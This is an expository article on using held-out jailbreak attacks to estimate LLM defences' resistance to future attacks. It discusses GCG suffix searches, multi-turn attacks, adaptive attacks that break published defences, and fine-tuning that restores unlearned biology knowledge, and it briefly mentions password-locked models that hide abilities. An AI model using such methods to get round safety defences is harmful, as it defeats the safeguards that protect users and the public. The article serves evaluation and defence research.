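# Held-out jailbreak attacks as stand-ins for future attacks in tests of AI defences

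## What a held-out attack is and what the test is meant to show

A held-out jailbreak test measures how well an AI language model's defences resist attacks that played no part in building those defences. Developers train their models to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help making a weapon, and a jailbreak is an attempt to make a model comply anyway. People keep inventing new jailbreaks, so a developer about to release a model would like to know how it will fare against ones that don't exist yet. Evaluators can't test against those, so they use existing jailbreaks that the developer kept away from the defence while building it, and they treat a good result as evidence of how the model will handle future attacks.

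### Jailbreaks, defences and attack success rate

Most jailbreaks disguise a request. *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak research by Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), describes an attacker who turns a harmful prompt that the model would normally refuse into one that it answers. Some attackers append a string of odd-looking text found by a search algorithm. Others have a second language model reword the request repeatedly, or spread it over a long conversation. Methods that work in a similar way form an attack family.

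A harmless example makes it easier to see how the tests work, because disputes about what counts as harmful can obscure this. In *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024) gave their models a single rule, never to write the word "purple". They collected 3,552 questions that invite the word. Without a defence, Vicuna, an open model, avoided it in only 10.9% of its answers. A jailbreak here is any prompt that gets a defended model to write "purple".

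Developers can place a defence at several points between the prompt and the answer. In refusal training, they train the model further on examples of good and bad answers until it stops giving the bad ones. Kim and colleagues did this with answers marked by whether they contained "purple". With the better of two training methods, their models avoided the word in every answer to the ordinary test questions. Adversarial training adds jailbreaks to the training examples so the model also learns to refuse disguised requests. An input classifier is a separate program that screens prompts before they reach the model, and an output classifier screens answers before they reach the user. A plain text search would work as an output classifier for the purple rule, but no such search exists for "dangerous chemistry advice".

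Each of these defences involves many small decisions, including which examples to train on, which settings to use, how suspicious a prompt must look before the classifier blocks it, and which of several trained versions to release. Defence tuning refers to all of these decisions, not only the training.

The usual measure of an attack is its success rate, the share of attempts in which it obtains the forbidden behaviour. If an attacker makes 200 attempts and the model writes "purple" in 30 of them, the rate is 15%. A person or program has to grade each attempt, and the choice of grader matters a good deal when the forbidden behaviour is vaguer than a single word. According to *JailMeter* (2026), researchers have graded attacks so differently that estimates for the same jailbreak can differ dramatically between papers, so a rate is hard to interpret without knowing which grader was used. Rando,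 Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point to graders that count any answer other than a refusal as a success, even when the answer is harmless. They also describe an error in the defender's favour, in which a defence whose output filter resembles the grader can score almost perfectly while letting through dangerous answers that the grader misses.

### Held-out attacks and future attacks

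An input-space attack changes only the text the attacker types into the model. For example, an attacker might try to break the purple rule by adding a strange suffix to a question about colours. A model tampering attack changes the model itself, either its weights (the numbers it learned in training) or its internal activations (the intermediate values it computes while producing an answer), for instance by retraining it on a page of sentences about purple curtains.

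A held-out attack exists when the evaluator runs the test, but the developer kept it out of defence tuning. A future attack is one that nobody has devised by then, or that the evaluator does not know about. Because evaluators cannot run future attacks, they measure how often held-out attacks succeed and use the result as a proxy. Researchers sometimes state this substitution outright. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) note that unforeseen attacks are "by definition, ones that we do not have access to".

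Evaluators differ in how much they hold out. Kim and colleagues produced ten suffixes with GCG, a search algorithm that uses the model's gradients to find text that pushes it towards a chosen answer. They trained their models to resist those suffixes, then tested them on ten more from the same algorithm, so the test held out individual suffixes but not the method that produced them.

Other experiments withhold whole families of attacks. One version of the *AttentionSwitch* defence (2026), trained only on harmful requests without jailbreaks, rejected 96.44% of attacks on average, compared with 96.58% for a version also trained on human-written jailbreaks and GCG strings. In *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026), a detector was tested in 55 configurations, each leaving out one source of jailbreaks, and blocked 67.5% of the attack prompts that had previously succeeded.

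Some benchmarks hold out the requests but use public attacks. *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) describes a safety test with a practice set of prompts for developers and a separate official set "to deter overfitting". The paper's draft jailbreak test builds on this safety test. It takes its prompts from the practice set and disguises them with widely known attacks, so a developer could have trained on both the prompts and the attacks. "Held-out" therefore means little unless the evaluator specifies whether the developer lacked access to an attack string, an attack method, a family of attacks or a request.

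### Why evaluators use the proxy

Testing a defence on the same attacks that its developer used to tune it rewards memorisation. A model trained on ten adversarial suffixes may have learned to recognise only those ten strings, but it would still get a perfect score on a test made of them. The standard remedy, which predates chatbots, is to hold some attacks back for the test. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) tested image classifiers on attacks that the classifiers had not met in training, including four new ones, because real adversaries change their methods. Existing defences gave little protection against these attacks.

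Holding attacks back solves the memorisation problem, but it does not give evaluators a random sample of future attacks. A pollster can estimate an average by drawing at random from a population of voters, but there is no list of future jailbreaks to draw from. Evaluators also tend to care more about the worst attack than the average one, and random sampling is a poor way to find worst cases. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure, but an attacker who deliberately searches for one may find it much sooner.

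Testers cannot try every prompt. Che and colleagues note that there are vastly more strings of 20 tokens (the word fragments that a model processes) than particles in the known universe. Researchers studying image classifiers dealt with a similar problem by limiting how far an attacker could alter each picture. Rando and colleagues argue that no comparable limit makes sense for jailbreaks, because the model should never give the harmful answer, whatever the prompt looks like.

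A fixed set of known attacks also costs little to run, and other laboratories can repeat the test. Most importantly, it puts different defences through the same test. If every defence faced an attack built for it, the scores would reflect the skill of the attackers as well as the strength of the defences. MLCommons, an association that develops benchmarks for the AI industry, relies on a common set of attacks for its Resilience Gap, which is the share of safe answers under ordinary conditions minus the share under attack, with the same grader used for both. A model that answers safely 95% of the time in ordinary use and 80% of the time under attack has a gap of 15 percentage points. MLCommons reports that none of the 39 models it tested did as well under attack as in the ordinary safety test.

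Comparisons of defences use the same design. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) cites one study that ran 19 attacks against 9 defences and another that ran 9 attacks against 9 defences, and neither found a defence that was best overall. Separate tests with different attacks could hardly have established this. However, Rando and colleagues point out that companies often update closed models without announcing it, so an evaluator who reruns the same attacks a month later may be testing a different system.

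These tests mostly use prompts because most users of a closed model, one whose developer keeps the weights private, can only send it prompts through a chat window or a programming interface. Xu and colleagues find that most of the attacks in their survey need only this access, which makes them easy to repeat and automate. They may also take little expertise. The research nonprofit FAR.AI reports in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that some of its successful jailbreaks used building blocks that anyone could find on public forums and code repositories in about fifteen minutes.

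Restricting a test to prompts means adopting a threat model, a set of assumptions about what the attacker can do. Carlini and colleagues say a threat model should specify the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, and they argue that without one a security claim is either impossible or trivially easy to refute. Assuming that the attacker can type anything but has no access to the weights is reasonable for a closed model, but not for an open-weight model, which an attacker can download and retrain.

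### The argument in five premises

*Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of defences that act on the prompt, recommends that anyone about to rely on a defence begin by writing down what it assumes. The same advice suits the test. An evaluator observes that a defence resists held-out attacks and concludes that it will resist future attacks. The conclusion follows only with the help of further premises:

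1. The test attacks did not shape defence tuning.
2. Future attacks exploit the same weaknesses as the test attacks.
3. Attacks do not change much over time.
4. Attackers do not tailor their attacks to the defence.
5. The test attacks are numerous and strong enough to support the reported number.

Premise 1 is stricter than it looks, because tuning covers more than training data. Suppose the purple team trains five versions of its model, tests them all on the ten test suffixes and releases the version with the best score. No version trained on those suffixes, but the team used them to choose which version to release, so that version's score will tend to overstate its performance on new suffixes. Withheld attacks can also influence a defence in ways that are harder to see. The version of *AttentionSwitch* that trained on plain requests used the same training settings as the version that trained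 on every family. If the researchers chose those settings while watching results on all the families, the withheld families had some influence on both versions.

A defence can fully meet this requirement and still fail against a new attack that works differently, which is why the argument needs premise 2. If the purple model has learned to distrust questions that end in gibberish, it should also resist new gibberish prompts next year. But what it learned may not help when a user spends six friendly messages writing a story about a vineyard and then asks for the colour of the grapes. *Breaking the Assumptions* gives evidence of this kind of gap in real defences, where results on single prompts did not predict results on multi-turn conversations for any of the six models. The paper treats a test on one surface as evidence about that surface only.

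Premise 3 can fail even if premise 2 holds. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the purple defence lets through 1% of suffix attempts and 40% of role-play attempts, and that the test consists of 90% suffix attempts and 10% role-play attempts. The reported attack success rate is 4.9%. A year later, attackers use role-play in 90% of attempts and suffixes in 10%. The rate is now 36.1%, although the defence has not changed and nobody has found a new weakness. Statisticians call this a distribution shift, a difference between the data used to build a system and the data it later receives.

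Premise 4 concerns what attackers do once they know, or can work out, what defence they face. A held-out attack existed before the evaluator tried it on this defence, and in that sense it is an attack by someone who does not know that the defence exists. An adaptive attack is one that the attacker designs or adjusts to defeat a particular defence. Against the purple model, the obvious adaptive attack is to run the suffix search again on the defended model.

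The last premise concerns the test itself. Ten failed suffixes are weaker evidence that a defence works than ten thousand, and a weak attack provides hardly any evidence however often it fails. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes a way to check for weak attacks, in which the evaluator builds a version of the defence that is vulnerable by construction and runs the original attack on it. If the attack fails against this version too, its failure against the real defence is not good evidence that the defence works.

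An evaluator with access to the developer's records can look into premises 1 and 5, since they concern work already done. The other three are forecasts about attackers, which even a carefully run test can't settle.

### What a failure proves and what a pass proves

A failed test requires almost none of this. If one prompt gets the defended model to write "purple", the model can break its rule, whether or not attackers adapt or jailbreaks change from year to year. It hardly matters whether the developer trained on the attack, since failing against an attack used in training is, if anything, worse. The evaluator has to show only that the grader judged the answer correctly and that the attack stayed within the threat model. The second condition comes from Carlini and colleagues, who hold that an attack outside the threat model may teach researchers something useful but does not disprove the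 claims made for the defence.

A little notation makes the asymmetry exact. Write r(a) for the success rate of attack a, H for the set of attacks in the test and A for the set of all attacks that the threat model allows. Because H is part of A,

highest r(a) in H ≤ highest r(a) in A.

The test therefore gives a lower bound on the worst case. If the best attack in the test succeeds 40% of the time, the worst case is at least 40%. If every attack fails, the lower bound is still 0%, as it was before the test. Kim and colleagues make the same point in terms of the defence, whose success rate against any one attack is an upper limit on its real strength. An evaluator can raise the lower bound with a single successful attack, but showing that the worst case is low would require ruling out every attack in A, which is why Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal".

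A pass is still useful to a buyer choosing between models. In FAR.AI's tests of four frontier models, a universal jailbreak was one that worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. The testers estimated that an attacker using their tools could find a jailbreak covering every domain they tested in Grok 4.5 for $58. They found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and they put the likely cost of finding one by the same means above $14,000. FAR.AI nevertheless declines to call the result a certificate of safety. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* likewise says that meeting its minimum standard does not certify a model as secure, though it describes falling short of that standard as "telling".

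After adversarial training, all three purple models kept the word "purple" out of 100% of their answers when they faced the ten unseen suffixes. Kim and colleagues then ran GCG again, this time against the newly trained models. With the new suffixes, the share of answers without "purple" fell to 8.7% for one model, 7.7% for another and zero for Vicuna. The training had made the attack harder. For the model that ended at 8.7%, the search now needed a suffix of 300 tokens and 2,300 steps, up from 100 tokens and 500 steps. But the 100% score didn't show how little extra work it would take to break the defence. The same problem appears beyond toy rules. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks to break 12 published defences, most of which had originally been reported to have attack success rates close to zero.

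## A study that states the proxy openly and relies on it

If adaptive prompts can undo a near-zero attack success rate, an evaluator may want a harsher test than a list of held-out prompts. Che and colleagues propose one in which they attack a model's weights and activations, even when the eventual attackers will only be able to send prompts. The idea comes from safety engineering, where designers make a building strong enough for several times the load they expect it to carry. By the same logic, a model that withstands attacks on its weights ought to withstand attacks through prompts alone.

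To check this, the researchers compared tampering results with the success of five held-out input-space attacks, which stood in for unforeseen ones. They cite *The Elicitation Game* by Hofstätter and colleagues (2025) for this use of held-out attacks. That paper stress-tests techniques for drawing out abilities that a model has but does not show. A "password-locked" model, for example, performs a task properly only when the prompt contains a password.

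### Models that had unlearned biology

Most of the evidence comes from unlearning, in which developers train a model to lose certain knowledge so that it can't give dangerous information even when it complies with a request. Che and colleagues started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open-weight chat model from Meta, and tried to remove biology knowledge that has both peaceful and harmful uses. They measured the remaining knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test. The original model answered 70% of the questions correctly, compared with about 25% expected from guessing.

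They applied eight unlearning methods and saved eight checkpoints (snapshots of the model) during each training run. They also included one model that another team had released, for a total of 65 models.

A model can also fail biology questions because the training has ruined it altogether. The researchers therefore gave each model an unlearning score:

unlearning score = (fall in WMDP-Bio accuracy − fall in general ability) ÷ (original WMDP-Bio accuracy − accuracy from guessing)

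General ability here is a weighted average of three benchmarks, one of which tests long written answers. Representation rerouting, a method that diverts the model's internal states when the forbidden topic comes up, cut accuracy from 0.70 to 0.26 and lowered general ability by only 0.01. Its score is (0.44 − 0.01) ÷ 0.45, or 0.96. Tamper Attack Resistance (TAR), which trains a model against a simulated attacker who keeps retraining it, cut accuracy by almost as much but lowered general ability by 0.38, so it scored 0.09. The TAR models often had trouble writing fluent English. Che and colleagues used the scores as weights in much of their analysis, so that broken models had little effect on the results.

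They then tried to bring the knowledge back with 11 attacks. The five input-space attacks were GCG; AutoPrompt, another gradient-guided search; BEAST, which searches using the probabilities the model assigns to text; a version of PAIR, in which a second model proposes and revises a suffix; and one prompt the researchers wrote by hand. Of the six tampering attacks, two disturbed the model's activations and one pruned it, deleting the 15% of weights that seemed to matter least. The other three fine-tuned the model, training it further on a small set of examples. One used harmless encyclopaedia text and two used biology papers.

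Each attack had to use the same suffix or modification for every question. An attack tailored to one question might have scored well by pushing the model towards the correct answer letter, without recovering any knowledge of biology.

The prompts were held out in a fairly strict sense, because the researchers adjusted the training settings to get steady progress and a high unlearning score, and no attack enters into that score. They also tried many-shot prompts, which fill the model's input with worked examples, and prompts translated into other languages, but dropped both because they consistently failed. Dropping them couldn't change which prompt attack came out best, but it did narrow the test. Both work quite differently from a suffix search, so without them the attacks standing in for unknown future ones were more alike.

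### What tampering revealed about the held-out prompts

For each method's best checkpoint, Che and colleagues give accuracy on WMDP-Bio before any attack, after the most effective prompt attack and after the most effective tampering attack:

| Model | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Gradient Difference | 25% | 27% | 67% |
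| Random Misdirection (RMU) | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 32% | 39% | 64% |
| Representation Noising | 29% | 30% | 65% |
| Erasure of Language Memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Representation Rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Tamper Attack Resistance (TAR) | 28% | 29% | 36% |
| PullBack & proJect | 31% | 32% | 64% |

Prompts recovered between 1 and 14 percentage points. Tampering recovered at least 31 points from every method except TAR. One fine-tuning attack raised accuracy by more than 25 points on six of the eight methods with only one training step.

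On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two attacks that fine-tuned the model on biology papers did at least as well as the best of the five prompt attacks. This is the basis for using tampering as a cautious estimate of how much a clever prompt might extract from a model. An evaluator can fine-tune the model, measure how much this extracts, and expect prompts to extract no more.

The estimate is very loose. For representation rerouting, the best prompt gained 2 points and tampering gained 40. This wide margin is reassuring in one respect, because a new prompt attack could be many times stronger than the old ones and still stay under the estimate. But it also shows that the prompts were weak. Against three of the methods, the best prompt gained only one point, so exceeding that gain is a weak test of the estimate.

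In their list of contributions, Che and colleagues mistakenly write that evaluators can use fine-tuning attacks to "conservatively over-estimate a model's robustness" to held-out prompts. Overestimating robustness would be unsafe, because a developer who relied on the estimate would take a weak model for a strong one. In their data, fine-tuning drew more harmful output from the models than prompts did, so it overstates vulnerability. A talk by co-author Casper (2025), *Powering up AI Capability Evaluations with Model Tampering Attacks*, correctly presents fine-tuning as a conservative estimate of how vulnerable a model is to prompts.

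Gentler kinds of tampering, such as disturbing the activations, pruning the weights and fine-tuning on harmless text, tended to succeed on the same models as the prompts did. An evaluator might therefore use them to rank models by how vulnerable they are to prompt attacks. The correlations had p-values near zero, but Che and colleagues say in a footnote that they don't use these values for a formal test, because the models are not independent of one another.

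They also applied principal component analysis to the full set of results, the gain of each attack on each model, to look for a few combined scores that reproduce most of the differences between models. One score would be enough if the gains from all 11 attacks rose and fell together perfectly, while unrelated gains would require nearly as many scores as attacks.

Three components explained 89% of the variation. Che and colleagues take this as a sign that the attacks exploit related mechanisms, although attacks can also succeed on the same models for different reasons. Part of the result reflects the choice of attacks, because the prompt attacks correlated with one another at between 0.78 and 0.97 and so nearly measured the same thing. The tampering attacks correlated less strongly, both with the prompt attacks and with one another.

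### The attack that the defence builders could not see

A forecast is easier to get right when the same people choose both the predictor and what it has to predict. The researchers who picked and configured the tampering attacks already knew GCG and the other four prompt attacks well. However, some members of the research team worked with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, which had an input-space attack it had not made public. They acted as a red team and ran this attack on the same 65 models, while the blue team had no access to it.

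The forecasts got worse, as tampering correlated less strongly with the institute's attack than in the earlier comparisons, though pruning and harmless fine-tuning still correlated with it. The better fine-tuning attack matched or beat the institute's attack on 60 of the 65 models, down from 64.

This result is less flattering but more informative, because the blue team didn't know about the attack when they did their work. They could not have shaped a defence around it, even by accident, or favoured tampering methods that happened to resemble it. For them it was a future attack in one of the two senses that matter. The fall from 64 to 60 also doesn't show that this comparison was easier for fine-tuning than the earlier one. Fine-tuning had to beat only one attack, rather than the best of five, yet it fell short on five models instead of one. The share of models on which the cautious estimate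 was too low rose from 1.5% to 7.7%.

The attack already existed, and the red team ran it with the same data and procedure as the other prompt attacks, so its results can't show what happens when methods change over the years. The institute also keeps the attack private, so outside readers can't judge how closely it resembles GCG.

Che and colleagues also used the institute's own test of biology capabilities, which has different questions from WMDP-Bio. Scores on the two tests correlate at 0.64, so the researchers first subtracted the part of the institute's score that WMDP-Bio accuracy predicted, and then checked whether tampering results predicted the remainder. The results predicted it only weakly, except those from pruning and harmless fine-tuning. The researchers conclude that tampering can be informative about new attacks but not necessarily about new tasks.

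### How much tampering adds to prompts

An evaluator usually has some prompt attacks already, so the practical question is whether tampering improves on them. Che and colleagues fitted linear regressions that predict the success of the most effective prompt attack on a model from the success of a few chosen attacks. They tested each regression on models from an unlearning method left out of the fitting. The six prompt attacks were the original five and the institute's.

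With four predictors, accuracy rose from 0.77 for prompts alone to 0.83 when tampering attacks were added. (An earlier version of the paper gives 0.77 and 0.82 with three predictors.) The researchers call these figures correlations in the main text, but the chart in their appendix plots R², the share of variation a regression explains. R² is normally the square of the correlation, so the two readings differ.

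The gain is modest, and the way the researchers chose the predictors favours it. For the score with tampering, they report the best result over every combination of attacks, including those that contain only prompts, so it could not have been lower than the score for prompts alone. There were also far more chances of a lucky fit, since before any attack is left out, 12 attacks yield 495 sets of four and six prompt attacks yield 15.

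Che and colleagues suggest that the experiment may instead understate the value of tampering. The two strongest prompt attacks, GCG and AutoPrompt, correlate at 0.88, so when the researchers withhold one from the predictors, the other is a close substitute. An evaluator facing a new attack can't count on having one so similar. This is a fair point about the size of the gain, but it also means that 0.77 probably overstates how well known prompt attacks predict unknown ones. When the researchers predicted average success across the prompt attacks instead of the highest, tampering did not consistently improve the predictions.

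### Nine models trained to refuse, or not to

Unlearning aims to remove knowledge from a model, while a jailbreak gets a model to answer requests it would otherwise refuse. To test whether their findings on unlearning extended to jailbreaks, Che and colleagues used nine off-the-shelf versions of the same Llama model. Developers had trained eight of them to refuse harmful requests and the ninth, an "uncensored" version, to comply with any request. An automatic grader scored how far each model's answers complied with harmful requests.

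Fine-tuning beat the best of the five prompt attacks on eight of the nine models, all except the uncensored one. Prompts also got slightly more than tampering did out of the original Llama in the table above, which had not been through unlearning. Neither exception much weakens a claim about defended models, because neither model had a relevant defence to remove.

The correlations carried over less well. With only nine models, the researchers found no clear evidence that the success of tampering attacks correlates with the success of the five prompt attacks. Three principal components explained 96% of the variation, a larger share than before, but nine models can't differ in many independent ways.

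The researchers also tried Cascade, a proprietary attack from the company Haize Labs that unfolds over several turns of conversation. They report in the main text that tampering success correlated well with Cascade's success, but add in an appendix caption that tampering did not tend to be more successful than Cascade. Tampering therefore did not give a cautious estimate for the only multi-turn attack in the study. An evaluator who had treated the fine-tuning results as an upper limit on what prompts could do would have set the limit too low. Cascade had several turns to succeed and the tampered models had only one, but the comparison is still relevant because chatbot users also get several turns.

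Another worry with off-the-shelf models is that their makers may have trained them on the attacks used in the test. This is partly true of two of the nine. One is a TAR model, whose makers trained it to keep refusing under fine-tuning attacks, and Che and colleagues then attacked it by fine-tuning. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2024) trained the other while disturbing its activations, in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*. Che and colleagues took their latent-space attack from that work, and Ewart, Hadfield-Menell and Casper co-wrote both papers. The examples of harmful compliance behind most of the attacks on the nine models also come from that project, although Che and colleagues describe these examples as held out.

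Both overlaps involve tampering. Nothing in the descriptions of the nine models suggests that anyone trained them on the five prompt attacks, so the proxy seems uncontaminated, though Che and colleagues had no control over which attacks the models' makers tried while choosing their settings. The overlaps make the predictor less reliable. Fine-tuning will elicit less from a model that was trained against fine-tuning, and unless that training helps just as much against prompts, the estimate for prompts will be less cautious than it looks. There is a hint of this in the unlearning results. Tampering beat the best prompt by only 7 points on the TAR model and by at least 23 points on every other unlearned model in the table, though TAR's damage to general ability may explain some of the difference.

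### Sixty-five models, eight training runs

Che and colleagues list as a limitation that every model in their study descends from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Later work suggests that patterns found in these models may not hold in other families. In the follow-up *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), including Casper, ran nine tampering attacks on 21 open-weight models from several families. They compared base models with versions trained further to be useful assistants, and found signs that the two differ in resistance to tampering. The difference went in opposite directions for Llama 3 and Qwen3, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba.

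The 65 models are also weaker evidence than their number suggests. Che and colleagues released the unlearned models as numbered checkpoints, eight per method, and checkpoints from the same training run have a great deal in common. If they mostly give the same result, the study is closer to eight trials than 65. Suppose that fine-tuning gave too low an estimate for 30% of unlearning methods. It would still pass all eight independent trials about 6% of the time (0.7 to the eighth power), whereas passing 64 of 65 independent trials would be practically impossible. The same doubt applies to the five failures against the institute's attack, which might reflect five separate weaknesses or a single training run.

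### A proxy that vouches for another predictor

In an ordinary held-out test, the evaluator uses held-out attacks to estimate directly how a defence will perform against future ones. Che and colleagues add a step by using held-out prompts to show that tampering is a good predictor, then recommending tampering to evaluators who are worried about future prompts. If the held-out prompts misrepresent future ones, the error carries over into the recommendation.

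Write T for a model's vulnerability to tampering, H for its vulnerability to the held-out prompts and F for its vulnerability to future prompts. The study measures how T relates to H. An evaluator wants to know how T relates to F. If T correlates with H at *a*, and H correlates with F at *b*, the correlation between T and F can lie anywhere in the range

*ab* ± √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²)).

If *a* = 0.8 and *b* = 0.6, which are invented but not pessimistic figures, the range runs from 0 to 0.96. Tampering could therefore be useless for forecasting future prompts even if it tracked the held-out prompts closely and they tracked future prompts fairly well. The experiment can't narrow the range, because nobody has measured *b*.

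The cautious estimate has some support that does not depend on H. For the method Erasure of Language Memory, tampering brought accuracy back to 71%, about where the original model started. A future prompt can hardly recover much more knowledge than the model had before anyone tried to remove it, so in that case the ceiling would probably hold whatever attackers invent. However, it holds because the evaluator has assumed that the defence does nothing. Casper also cites other studies in which fine-tuning drew out harmful capabilities at least as well as any rival method, even when the capability normally appeared only with a secret trigger. Those studies extend the evidence beyond one set of models, but they also compared fine-tuning only with methods that already existed.

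Casper concludes from this that resistance to fine-tuning on a few examples could be the basis of a safety case (a structured argument that a model is safe enough to deploy) for a closed-weight model. The inference is reasonable for a model that has such resistance, but finding one is difficult. Hossain and colleagues tried 40 settings of each attack on each model and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on a general benchmark by no more than a tenth. The worst harmfulness score was above 0.74 for all 21 models, on a scale from 0 to 1. Five of these models had extra defences, including versions of representation rerouting, TAR and latent adversarial training.

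All nine of those attacks were tampering attacks, so the benchmark doesn't show whether the success of tampering predicts the success of prompts. It does show that a ceiling gives an evaluator little information when every model comes close to it. Fine-tuning could defeat the safeguards of two closed models even if one resists almost every jailbreak prompt and the other fails on the first one tried. Their developers would still have to test prompts to tell the two models apart.

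## When resistance to one set of attacks implies resistance to another

Tests on today's prompts are evidence about next year's only if both work on the model in similar ways. Premise 2 assumes that they do. Researchers who study image classifiers encountered the same assumption before chatbots were common. Their experiments show that it can fail badly, and their theory gives the conditions it requires.

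### Attacks the classifiers had not met

An attacker fools an image classifier by altering a picture slightly so that the classifier gives it the wrong label. Most early work limited the size of the alteration in one of two ways. An L∞ limit lets the attacker change every pixel value by up to a small fixed amount. An L2 limit applies to the picture as a whole and caps the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Developers trained classifiers on pictures altered within one of these limits and usually tested them with the same kind of alteration.

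Kang and colleagues built a benchmark called ImageNet-UA to test other kinds of attack. Its expanded version from 2023 contains 19 attacks, 18 of them new, which warp pictures or cover them with things like snow, wood grain or coloured polygons. In the snow attack, for instance, a search algorithm adjusts the brightness of individual flakes until the classifier makes a mistake. Developers may tune a defence on eleven of the attacks but may not use the other eight in building it. The score is the average accuracy over those eight.

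A standard ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, labelled 76.1% of unaltered pictures correctly and averaged 1.6% under the eight attacks. A ResNet-50 trained against L∞ attacks reached 38.9% on an L∞ test but only 10.0% on the unseen attacks. One trained against L2 attacks reached 34.1% and 13.9%, so anyone choosing between the two by the usual L∞ test would have picked the model that did worse on the unseen attacks. A larger, newer network with no training against attacks scored zero on the L∞ test but 19.2% on the unseen attacks, higher than both of the attack-trained models.

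Averages like these also hide large differences between attacks. The L2-trained classifier got 39.7% of pictures right under the benchmark's JPEG attack, which alters a picture in its compressed form, but only 0.3% under the coloured polygons. Kang and colleagues define robustness to unforeseen attacks as average accuracy over a population of attackers, each of whom uses one method as well as possible. That measure is sensible if attackers choose their methods without regard to the defence, but an attacker who can try all eight will settle on the polygons.

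### Source and target

Kang and colleagues measured the failure without explaining when to expect it. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, supplied a formal account. They treat a threat model as a rule N that gives, for each input x, the set N(x) of inputs the attacker may put in its place. The set always includes x itself. The adversarial risk of a model f is then

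L_N(f) = average over (x, y) of the highest loss ℓ(f(x′), y) for any x′ in N(x),

where y is the correct label and the loss ℓ measures how wrong the model's output is. For each picture, one takes the attacker's best option, and then averages over pictures.

The developer trains against a source threat model S, and the attacker uses a target threat model T. If T lies entirely inside S, the developer has accounted for every option the attacker has, so L_T can't exceed L_S. Resistance to the source then implies resistance to the target with no further assumptions. Dai and colleagues call this a foreseen adversary. They reserve "unforeseen" for the case where T contains everything in S and more. L_T is then at least as high as L_S, and the definitions don't limit how much higher it can be.

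Whether an attack is new in this sense depends on how it can change the input, not on its name. In *Not So Robust After All*, Garaev, Rasheed and Khan (2023) tested a classifier trained against L2 attacks. It labelled 91% of pictures correctly, both when they were unaltered and under an L1 attack of size 0.5, where L1 size is the sum of the absolute changes. They count this as resistance to an unseen attack. But any change with an L1 size of 0.5 has an L2 size of at most 0.5, so these L1 attacks all fall within a set of L2 attacks against which the same classifier scored 75%. We would therefore expect the L1 attack to do no more damage than those L2 attacks.

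An L∞ attack of size 0.025 reduced accuracy to 54%, and one of size 0.25 reduced it to 6%. Garaev and colleagues conclude that L∞ attacks are the more dangerous kind, but the size of the attacks may explain part of the difference. The pictures have 3,072 pixel values, and changing each by 0.025 produces an L2 size of about 1.4, nearly three times the largest L2 attack they ran on that classifier. Changing each by 0.25 produces an L2 size of about 14.

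Testers measure risk on a limited sample of pictures, so Dai and colleagues write L̂_S for the measured source risk and split the total gap in two:

L_T − L̂_S = (L_T − L_S) + (L_S − L̂_S).

The last bracket is the sample part, which comes from testing only some pictures and tends to shrink as the sample grows. The bracket before it is the threat-model part, which comes from testing only some kinds of attack. Running the same attacks on ten times as many pictures does not change the threat-model part.

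### A bound on the threat-model gap

To limit the threat-model part, Dai and colleagues look inside the model. They divide it into a feature extractor h, which turns the input into a list of numbers, and a final classifier g, which turns those numbers into an answer. They then define the variation of the features under a threat model N:

V(h, N) = average over x of the largest distance ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖ for any x₁, x₂ in N(x).

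Variation is low if nothing the attacker can do changes the features much. Their main result is

L_T − L_S ≤ ρ · σ · V(h, T).

Here σ is the most that the output can change per unit of change in the features, and ρ is the most that the loss can change per unit of change in the output. The bound holds because T contains S, so the most damaging input in T(x) and the most damaging input in S(x) both belong to T(x), and their features are on average at most V(h, T) apart. The outputs can then differ by at most σ times that distance, and the losses by at most ρ times the difference in outputs. With ρ = 1, σ = 2 and a variation of 0.1, moving from the source attacks to the target attacks can add at most 0.2 to the average loss.

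The developer cannot compute V(h, T), since that would require knowing what the attacker will do. What the developer can compute is V(h, S). Dai and colleagues connect the two with an expansion function s, which must satisfy

s(V(h, S)) ≥ V(h, T)

for every feature extractor that the developer's type of model could learn. It must also increase with its argument, tend to zero as its argument does, and equal zero at zero. If such a function exists, the gap is at most ρ · σ · s(V(h, S)), and the developer can lower this limit by reducing the source variation, even without knowing the target. If none exists, a low source variation implies nothing about the target variation, and the bound gives no route from one set of attacks to the other.

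Resistance to one set of attacks doesn't always imply resistance to another. Suppose a model takes two numbers, (x₁, x₂), as input and uses only the feature h(x) = x₂, refusing whenever it is above zero. It refuses a harmful request represented by (0, 1). The test contains attacks that change the first number by up to 5 in either direction. They all fail because the feature stays at 1. The measured variation in the feature and the attack success rate are both zero, which looks like the best possible result.

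If the attacker can also move the second number by up to 2, the feature can take any value from −1 to 3, so its variation over all attacks is 4. The model complies at (0, −1). An expansion function would have to satisfy both s(0) = 0 and s(0) ≥ 4, which is impossible. More tests of the original kind would not have helped, because they would all have changed a number that the model ignores.

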